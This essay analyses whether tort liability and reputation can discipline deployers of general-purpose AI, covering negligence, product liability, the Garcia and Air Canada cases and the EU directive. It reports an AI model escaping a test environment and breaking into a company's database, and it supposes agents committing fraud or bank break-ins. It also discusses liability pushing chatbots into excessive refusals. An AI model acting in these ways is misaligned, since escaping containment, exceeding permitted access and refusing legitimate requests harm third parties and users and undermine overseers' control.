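# Can tort liability and reputation alone discipline deployers of general-purpose AI?

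## The claim, and how liability is supposed to produce care

General-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task. Companies use them to answer customers, draft documents and write software, and some now let them act as agents with little human supervision. When such a system causes harm, the injured person can often sue for money under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Customers who learn of the harm may also leave. A company that expects either loss has a reason to take care beforehand. Economists call this effect deterrence.

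The limits of deterrence matter a good deal in the United States, where few binding rules apply before a company releases a model. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that, until that changes, the common law of torts, which judges develop case by case, will largely govern frontier AI development.

### The claim and its weaker form

The claim is that damages awards and lost business already make companies that deploy general-purpose AI careful enough, so statutes written specifically for AI are unnecessary. In economics, "careful enough" means as careful as the company would be if it bore all the losses it caused to others.

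Versions of this argument are common in the current American debate. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues that existing law makes companies answer for harm and so gives developers strong reason to prevent it. He cites a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal found Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm also thinks that thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than a legislature drafting rules for hypothetical ones. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* treats most supposedly new AI harms as familiar legal problems involving new technology, and prefers remedies after the fact to rules set in advance. The American Enterprise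 Institute's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* adds the objection that special liability rules for AI-aided decisions would discourage companies from adopting the technology at all.

Few of these authors rely on tort and reputation alone. Chisholm lists consumer-protection, civil-rights, antitrust and securities law among the laws that already apply, and public agencies enforce much of that law. The International Center for Law & Economics argues mainly against a patchwork of state laws, and leaves dangers on the scale of human extinction to Congress. The claim that tort liability and reputation are enough is therefore stronger than what most of these authors argue, and a good part of their case could hold even if that claim is false.

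Some public figures go nearly that far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in September 2026 that people on the "technolibertarian right", among them the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, had begun to use liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus (2026) replies in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that commercial aviation has both and needs both. He had faced a similar argument at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley countered that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself. Hawley had the stronger argument on deterrence, since a company can respond to a lawsuit it fears long before anyone files it. But he was proposing that Congress create a new federal right to sue over harm from AI, which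 would itself have been an AI statute.

The weaker claim is that liability should be the main tool, supplemented by others. Its best-known defender is the law professor Gabriel Weil. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the problem of negative externalities. A company that trains or deploys a powerful model creates risks for people outside the transaction, and the product's price does not reflect those risks. Weil argues that making the company pay for the harm corrects this directly. He accepts that other instruments must fill gaps, such as harms for which no court would award damages. He also wants tort law changed to include strict liability (payment for harm caused, however careful the defendant was), larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He would have legislatures enact these changes because courts may move too slowly. Weil is therefore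 arguing for a certain kind of AI statute, though his position is sometimes mistaken for the stronger claim.

Others give liability a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, call it "important, albeit subsidiary" and would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers that submit to certification by private, government-authorised bodies gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of a model.

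### Tort law and the people it connects

In a tort, one private party wrongs another and owes money for it, whether or not the two had an agreement. Most torts are mundane. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, lists car accidents, a punch in the face, a scratched car, medical malpractice and defective products. The usual basis for liability is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. Strict liability is an exception that courts keep mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives, and product liability has its own rules for makers and sellers. Each of the 50 American states has its own tort law, which a legislature can change.

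Three roles recur in disputes over AI. The developer is the company that trains a model. The deployer is whoever puts the model into use with customers, staff or the public, and a developer that runs its own chatbot is both. The user is the person who gives the system its instructions or questions. In the Air Canada case, the airline was the deployer and the passenger was the user. The victim may hold none of these roles. If a user tells an AI agent to make money and the agent breaks into a stranger's bank account, the stranger has had no dealings with the developer, the deployer or the user.

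The chain is often longer than this. Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) traces it from chip manufacturers to end users, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places application builders, who turn a model into a product, between developers and deployers. The safety report gives this spread of responsibility as one reason to doubt whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. But one company and one victim are enough to introduce the theory of deterrence.

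### The model of care

The standard account is a small piece of mathematics, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out step by step. Let x be the amount a company spends on care. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, though each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. Let h be the harm if the accident happens. The total expected cost to society is then

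x + p(x)h

that is, the spending on care plus the average loss from accidents. Some level of spending, x\*, makes this sum as small as possible. Below x\*, another dollar of care would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm; above it, less.

A company that pays nothing for accidents minimises x alone, so it spends nothing on care. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost becomes x + p(x)h, which is also society's expected cost, so it chooses x\* without anyone telling it what x\* is. The court only needs to know how large the harm was.

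Negligence also leads to the same level of care. The court sets the standard of due care at x\* and awards h against any company that spent less. Spending more than x\* gains the company nothing, because x\* already frees it from liability. Spending less makes it liable for the full harm, which raises its total expected cost above the cost of complying, so it spends x\*. However, negligence demands much more of the court, which must work out what the best level of care would have been and find out what the company actually did.

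Suppose a deployer is about to release an AI product that has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm. For $1 million, the company can test the product and fix what the tests uncover, which cuts the chance to 2%. The company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 5% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $5 million. If it must pay for all the harm, releasing the product untested costs it $5 million on average. Testing first costs $1 million and leaves $2 million in expected damages, so the company tests because the total is only $3 million.

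Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the remaining 2% risk. Under negligence, a deployer that has tested properly owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so the victims bear the expected $2 million in harm. Suppose the product would earn $2.5 million before the cost of testing and accidents. Testing and the remaining harm cost $3 million in total, so society would be better off without the product. Under strict liability, the deployer would expect to lose $500,000 and would drop the product, but under negligence it would expect to make $1.5 million and would go ahead. Shavell shows more generally that negligence can produce the right care in each activity and still allow too much of the activity.

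Negligence also gives too little incentive to take precautions that courts cannot easily build into the standard of care. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives research and development as an example. This is a problem for AI because many of the precautions that would matter most do not exist yet. Weil therefore argues that negligence encourages companies only to adopt well-established safety practices, while strict liability would also reward them for finding new ones.

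Lost business enters the calculation in much the same way as damages. If D is the damages the company expects to pay after an accident, and R is the reputational penalty, the business it loses because people trust it less, then under strict liability the company minimises x + p(x)(D + R). The claim that tort and reputation suffice then means that D + R is close enough to h. In the example, testing lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so it is worth 3% of D + R to the company. It pays for itself as long as an accident would cost the company more than about $33 million, a third of the harm. D + R can fall that far below h without changing the decision because the example offers only a choice between testing and not testing. A company that can choose among many levels of testing will spend less on it whenever D + R is even slightly below h.

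Markets can give sellers the right incentives without liability in the special case where customers are the only victims and know exactly how risky each product is, because they will pay less for a riskier one. Shavell adds that liability becomes potentially useful once customers' knowledge is imperfect. People who are not party to the sale cannot influence the seller through the price. Askell, in *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, lists market incentives, liability law and regulation as the standard ways to induce firms to make safe products, and argues that where they are too weak, competition can push firms' spending on safety below the socially optimal level.

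### Liability or regulation: Shavell's four considerations

The model's good result depends on the assumptions that victims always sue, courts measure the harm correctly, and the company can pay. Regulation, meaning safety rules that a public authority sets and enforces before anyone is hurt, does not depend on these assumptions but has its own difficulties. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, reduced the choice between liability and regulation to four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm they cause, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

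The best argument for using liability to govern AI is that companies know more about their systems than regulators do. A regulator who writes a rule has to know which precautions are worth their cost, whereas liability leaves that judgement to the company. Weil stresses that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, including the leading laboratories, and that those laboratories have most of the relevant expertise. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who disagree with him about much else, also expect large gaps in information and technical competence between regulators and frontier companies. The argument applies better to developers than to deployers, because a hospital or retailer that rents access to someone else's model may know its own customers well but know very little about the model. Ramakrishnan has a more basic worry. Society relies on developers to discover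 and understand the risks of their own systems, and Ramakrishnan considers tort liability inadequate for frontier AI and in certain respects "actively perverse".

Liability looks adequate for most ordinary accidents caused by a large company, because the company can pay for them. But a firm can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Shavell observes that firms often cause harms well above what they own. A start-up with a popular product and little capital fits that description, as would any company after a large enough catastrophe.

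Harm from AI seems less likely to lead to a lawsuit than harm from most products. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Weil is more hopeful. He expects harms from AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace than those of greenhouse gases, which he would tax instead. But greenhouse gas harms are very hard to trace, so many harms from AI could be easier to trace and still never reach a court. In theory, higher damages can make up for missing suits. If only one injurer in four has to pay, awards of four times the harm restore the right incentive, but courts would have to know that fraction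 and be willing to increase damages accordingly.

Liability has a modest advantage in administrative cost because courts and lawyers act only after harm has happened, while a regulator must inspect careful and careless companies alike. But each case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell thought that societies had, for the most part, sensibly used liability for typical torts and direct regulation for major hazards to health and the environment. General-purpose AI does not fit neatly into either category. A chatbot that misstates a refund policy does a small harm to an identifiable customer, who knows whom to sue. The same kind of model could help a criminal write a computer worm that damages property in many countries, which is much closer to an industrial hazard than to a typical tort.

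Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), put the two systems into one model. Regulation alone fell short because the regulator knew too little about the risk, and liability alone fell short because some injurers escaped suit or could not pay in full. Either could work better than the other, but using both was generally better than using one. The case for relying on liability and reputation alone for AI therefore depends on few deployers escaping payment, or on regulators knowing so little that their rules would add too little to justify the cost.

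## What negligence and product liability require of an AI company

A lawsuit deters a company only if the victim has a fair chance of winning it. In the United States, a person injured by an AI system will usually sue for negligence, product liability, or both. Ramakrishnan notes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Courts are still working out how far product liability applies to them.

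### The elements of negligence

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a general-purpose chatbot on its website. A customer asks how much of a common painkiller she can safely take, the chatbot gives a figure twice the maximum dose, and she suffers liver damage. To win a negligence claim, she must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is easy to establish in this case. A company whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally owes reasonable care to the people it endangers. Judges make exceptions on policy grounds, which can end a case before a jury hears it. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. An AI company might win a similar ruling over a very general capability that criminals also find useful, such as sending e-mails quickly, but the pharmacy could hardly expect such a ruling for advice to its own customer about a medicine.

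Breach means failing to take the care that a reasonably careful company would have taken in the same position. The customer might show that the pharmacy never tested the chatbot on questions about doses, or that it ignored complaints about earlier mistakes. She does not have to explain what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan compares such cases with suits over badly supervised employees, in which courts look at training and accident rates without requiring anyone to explain how the employee's brain works.

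A pending case against OpenAI illustrates the kind of evidence plaintiffs might use to show breach. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed.

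Causation has two parts, factual and proximate cause, which RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* treats separately. For factual cause, the customer must show that she would not have been injured if the pharmacy had taken reasonable care, which can be hard to prove with an opaque model. For proximate cause, she must show that the injury was not too remote a consequence of the pharmacy's negligence. Damage is easy to show because she was physically injured. She can claim her medical costs and compensation for pain, and a jury may add punitive damages if the pharmacy knew of the danger and recklessly ignored it.

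### Lost money and distress

The case is different if the chatbot costs someone money but does no physical harm. American law generally imposes no duty to take care against purely economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not follow from injury to the plaintiff's body or property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on accountants' careless audit of a company. New York's highest court denied the lender compensation because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants.

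A deployer's own customers are better placed than strangers, because a contract or an invitation to rely on advice can create the relationship that strangers lack. The Air Canada passenger, whose loss was purely financial, had bought his ticket from the airline. But a Canadian tribunal decided that case, and Ramakrishnan doubts that American contract or agency law would hold a small business to an offer made by its malfunctioning chatbot. At present the customer would have no claim against the developer either.

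Third parties fare worse. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep an online shop profitable, and the agent defrauds someone to do it. A person who did this would commit the tort of deceit, but deceit requires intent, and no human intended the fraud. The victim would have no negligence claim either, even if the developer had carelessly failed to test the agent for this behaviour. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". On this account, existing doctrine treats the developer like the owner of an escaped parrot whose chatter about share prices costs a listener money, and holds neither liable.

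The rules on emotional harm are similarly narrow. A plaintiff can recover for distress alone if, for example, she saw a close relative killed through the defendant's negligence or was herself in danger of physical injury. Selling someone a product is rarely enough. In 2011 a New Jersey appeals court held that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians distressed after eating meat it had served them, and also rejected their product liability claim. Under these rules, a child who suffers severe distress but no physical injury after a chatbot draws her into sexual conversation would probably have no negligence claim.

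In the deterrence model, the damages a company expects to pay, D, are therefore close to zero for many frauds on strangers and much emotional harm, however careless the company has been. Consumer-protection law may cover some of these harms, but it is separate from tort law.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that behave in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did the same. There is some precedent in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who committed the fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far, because a developer might then owe damages to users who grieve when it retires a favourite model. No court has yet adopted the narrower duty for AI, so a company deciding today how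 much to spend on testing has little reason to assume it will apply.

### Defective products

Product liability depends more on the product than on the seller's conduct. Every business that sells or distributes a defective product, from the manufacturer to the shop, is liable for the harm the defect causes to people or property. A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings.

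A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, such as a cracked bottle. The idea seldom fits AI, because a model's dangerous tendencies are usually present in every copy.

The risk-utility test, one of two tests courts use for defective design, compares the design's dangers with its benefits. In California, a plaintiff who shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury wins unless the company proves that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. Many other states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The pharmacy's customer could point to a chatbot that takes doses only from the official label.

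Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits her better, since consumers don't expect a pharmacy to recommend twice the maximum dose. She could also claim a warning defect if the pharmacy had not told customers that the chatbot's figures might be wrong.

Lawyers often call product liability strict, but the risk-utility and warning tests are close to negligence in practice. Ramakrishnan considers the consumer-expectations test arguably the only truly strict design rule, and even under that test a court could usually reach the same result by inferring negligence from the accident.

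Ramakrishnan also worries that talk of "design" will mislead juries. An automated training process finds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers do not design them the way an engineer designs a brake. If a developer's failing was that it tested too little, or that its staff did not watch for misuse, asking about an alternative design addresses the problem only indirectly. The law professor Catherine Sharkey replies that a plaintiff can cite choices about training data and testing in support of a product claim. That is true, but a confused jury could still harm the plaintiff's case, because under a 1998 California decision, a jury that finds a design free of defects cannot find that the company designed it negligently.

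Courts have not settled whether product liability applies to software. They have traditionally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected product liability claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal court in the same state allowed product liability claims over some of the platforms' features to proceed. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product.

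### The Garcia ruling

The first major decision on how these questions apply to chatbots was *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional and other characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on it, and he died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

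The judge let most of the case proceed. On negligence, the judge held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control, which was enough for a duty of care. Garcia had also argued that the company's control over its chatbots gave it a special relationship with her son, but she cited no authority for this. Claims for defective design, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment also survived, as did a negligence claim based on a Florida criminal statute about sexual conduct towards children online. Google still faced claims that it had supplied a component and aided the wrong. The judge permanently dismissed one claim, Garcia's own for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and in any case it was not directed at her and she was not present. The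 court left open whether it had jurisdiction over the founders.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Character.AI was a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that these alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible. Some summaries describe the holding more broadly. Ramakrishnan, for example, writes that the court held that a chatbot built on a large language model is a product.

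The distinction would make the pharmacy customer's claim harder, because her injury came directly from the chatbot's words. She would have to attribute the injury to a feature of the app, such as the lack of any check against the official label. A court might accept that, but if every wrong answer counted as a missing check, the distinction would have little effect.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case along with four related suits. No jury considered it, and no court decided whether the companies had been careless, whether the app had caused the death, or whether the judge had been right about products. The settlement shows that a claim that survives a motion to dismiss can be worth money to a plaintiff. The judge's ruling is weak precedent, because it came from one federal trial court applying Florida law and other courts are free to disagree.

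### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants' broadest argument in *Garcia* was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. The court agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but the judge was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's choice of message from an AI tool that itself determines what to remove. The company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model communicate anyone's ideas.

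FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the court's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the judge was uncomfortable with the question and highlights the words "at this stage". The criticism has some force, since the ruling postponed the issue. The settlement then ruled out an appeal. If a higher court protects chatbot output as speech, suits over what a chatbot said will become much harder to win, but suits over missing age checks will be less affected.

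Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, is a separate defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it has protected social media companies from many suits over their users' posts. But a chatbot composes its own answers, so a company would struggle to argue that someone else provided them. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, though the court in *Garcia* did not rule on Section 230. Stan also counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June 2026, when Florida became the first state to sue the company, so judges may soon address both defences further.

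### Internal use, stolen models and free releases

Even if every court accepted that AI is a product, product liability would apply only to products that a business sells or distributes, and several serious risks involve no sale.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent on message boards. The agent tells a psychotic stranger that his delusions about his brother are true, and the stranger attacks the brother. The developer has not sold or distributed the agent, so the brother has no product liability claim, but he can sue for negligence. Internal use can also harm other companies. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and broke into another company's database.

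Theft raises the same problem for product liability. If a developer guards a model's weights badly and an insider steals them, the developer has distributed nothing. Negligence can still cover the failure to guard them. The Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation possessing anthrax could owe a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use, and a court could reason similarly about a dangerous model.

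Releasing a model's weights for free is harder to classify. A company that gives weights away to promote its other products is arguably distributing them commercially, so product liability may apply. It almost certainly doesn't apply to a release without a commercial motive. Courts could extend product liability to such releases, but everyone in the chain of distribution is liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who built a free app on the model might then be liable too.

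The restriction matters to ordinary deployers as well as laboratories. A bank that uses an AI agent to process its own paperwork does not sell an AI product. An outsider harmed by the agent's mistakes would have to prove that the bank was negligent, or try to bring a product liability claim against the agent's supplier.

### Weil and Ramakrishnan on strict liability

Weil thinks negligence leaves out the most important decision an AI company makes, and in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers treating the training and deployment of advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. That doctrine makes people pay for the harm they cause through uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes care.

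Weil's argument builds on Shavell's point that negligence law can make people act carefully and still allow too much of a risky activity. No court will call a careful truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route, even though the detour exposes more pedestrians to danger. Weil sees AI development the same way. Courts ask whether a company skipped a reasonable precaution, but some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. Weil wrote in a 2026 manuscript that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in those cases.

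Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge likewise said in 1951 that a cricket club should not play on a ground if doing so creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan argues that social norms allow scenic drives but not the release of a system that a company knows it cannot control. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In every case, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

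Ramakrishnan is right that the decision to release a product can itself be negligent. But the drug in the case was too harmful for anyone, whereas a general-purpose model is useful to many people. The deployer in the earlier example had tested its product properly, yet the product would still cost society $500,000 more than it earned. It is hard to imagine a jury finding the release negligent over that difference, and a judge might not let the jury decide the question. Weil's objection therefore holds for products that do slightly more harm than good, but it is much weaker for a plainly reckless release.

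Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that it would suppress benefits to other people. A company collects only part of the value its model creates, so if it must pay for all the harm, it will hold back worthwhile uses. If the pharmacy had to pay whenever someone used its chatbot's accurate dosing information to harm themselves, it would have good reason to make the chatbot refuse far more questions than it should. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market for the same reason.

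Weil and Shavell would subsidise the benefits and keep strict liability for the harms. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about each answer. The company would take the money and still make the chatbot refuse, unless the subsidy depended on which answers it gave and when, which would be hard for any government to arrange. But a deployer whose chatbot refuses too much will also lose customers, so the market already rewards some of the benefits. Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest for benefits that reach people who pay nothing.

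Strict liability for a few dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, would avoid much of this cost but would face obstacles in court. Judges have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them, including gun sellers. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, an activity in common use cannot qualify for strict liability, and more companies will soon have models with dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities are also hard to define. An AI system that attacks power grids on its own is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in software can help an attacker or a defender. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability can give a company worse incentives than negligence when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets.

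In *Untangling AI Liability*, an article due in 2027, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey would apply negligence to some harms from AI, product liability or strict liability to others, and no liability to the rest. This seems more sensible than applying one rule to both a wrong dose and a designed pathogen. However, courts would still have to decide which rule covers which harm, and a company cannot predict its liability until they do.

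### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Strict liability clearly helps victims because they do not have to prove carelessness. Under negligence, the pharmacy's customer may have to obtain internal records and pay experts to interpret them. Those costs lower the settlement she can expect and may stop her from suing. Suitable experts may be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access.

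Ramakrishnan proposes to give victims much of this advantage within negligence law. Courts already use a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a jury to infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes. Ramakrishnan would extend this doctrine to AI, so that a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take her case to the jury without further evidence of breach. In a stronger version, the company would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

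The outcome then depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates clear public expectations of safety, or behaviour contrary to what the developer intended. A chatbot that encourages suicide meets all of them. One that recommends twice the maximum dose of a drug would almost certainly qualify too. A plausible but wrong diagnosis would not, because careful doctors also make such mistakes. The patient would therefore have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way.

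Under the proposal, plaintiffs who can rely on an inference of carelessness would have less reason to search a company's records than plaintiffs who must prove it, and what plaintiffs find in those records can inform regulators and the public. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to keep looking, because evidence of serious wrongdoing increases damages, and points out that the early suits against OpenAI already contain detailed allegations about rushed testing. The proposal would make careless deployment more expensive in the clearest cases, but it would not help victims to whom the company owes no duty.

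### The revised European directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still debating. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

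The victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts may consider its ability to keep learning after release.

The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, which is close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. The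 company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

European victims will still face several of the American limits. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which helps some distressed users, but it excludes purely economic loss and free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Information as such is not a product, which may revive the argument in *Garcia* over whether an app or its words caused the harm. A company can also escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

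The directive applies mainly to manufacturers and others who supply products. A hospital that merely uses an AI system will usually face a claim for fault under national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims of careless deployers in Europe must therefore rely on national law for any help with proof.

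## How responsibility is divided among developer, deployer and user

Suppose a hardware retailer licenses a general-purpose model and builds a customer-service agent on it. A customer asks the agent how to clear a blocked drain. It recommends two products that give off chlorine gas when mixed, and the gas damages her lungs. Neither product is defective, and both carry accurate warnings. The developer trained the model, the retailer deployed it and the customer followed its advice, so each may have to bear part of the loss.

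### Whom the customer can sue

The retailer is the obvious defendant. She could sue it for negligence on much the same grounds as the pharmacy's customer. Product liability would help her less, since neither of the two products the retailer sold her was defective and it offered the agent as a free service.

She can also sue the developer, although she has had no dealings with it, because a developer can foresee that businesses will use its model to serve the public. If the court accepts that a model is a product, she could claim that it was a defective component of the retailer's agent. The developer would reply that the retailer wrote the agent's instructions and chose what the agent could discuss.

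If the developer and the deployer were both careless, the jury can divide the fault between them by percentage. It can also assign a share to the customer for ignoring the labels, which usually reduces her award. In some states she can then collect the whole award from either company, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. In other states each company owes only its own share, so she bears the loss if one of them cannot pay.

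A claim against the deployer can be quite simple, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt bought two tickets after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that correctly said they could not apply after travelling. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

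The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and customers had no reason to trust one part of its website over another. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for itself, and called it "a remarkable submission".

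Nobody had to establish who had built the chatbot or how it worked. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, won C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, and the airline had 14 days to pay. The decision carries little weight as precedent because it comes from a Canadian small-claims body. Air Canada might have done better with its other defence, that its contract terms protected it, if it had submitted the relevant terms.

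### Who can prevent the harm

A lawsuit improves safety only if whoever pays for the harm could have prevented it cheaply. The developer controls the model's training and general safeguards, while the retailer controls the agent's instructions, the systems it can use, when it must hand over to an employee, and whether anyone checks its conversations. In the drain example, the retailer could have made the agent take safety advice only from product labels. The developer could have trained the model to recognise dangerous mixtures, which would have protected the customers of every business that uses the model.

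A company that both develops and deploys a system can make repairs in either role. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Amazon's Alexa suggested in December 2021 that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Amazon quickly released an update to block such answers.

Divided responsibility is a bigger problem when one precaution by the developer would protect many deployers. Suppose 500 retailers use the model, and bad safety advice causes an expected $10,000 of harm a year at each, or $5 million in all. The developer can halve that harm for $1 million a year, which prevents $2.5 million in harm. But if it pays only 10% of the damages, it saves only $250,000 and has no financial reason to act. It would have to pay at least 40% of the damages to recover what it spends. No single retailer would pay for the work either, because each would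 save at most $5,000.

In theory, the retailers could solve this by paying more for a safer model, since their combined savings would be more than twice the cost. But few retailers know enough about models to tell which is safer.

### What the contracts shift

Contracts often decide which company ultimately bears the loss. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on its models, provide the service "as is", with no promise of accuracy. The business must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and must warn its own users to check factual claims. The terms cap each side's liability, expressly including liability for negligence and strict product liability, at the fees the business paid in the previous 12 months.

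Suppose the hardware retailer had accepted these terms, paid $60,000 in fees and owed the injured customer $2 million. It could recover at most $60,000 from the developer, however careless the developer had been.

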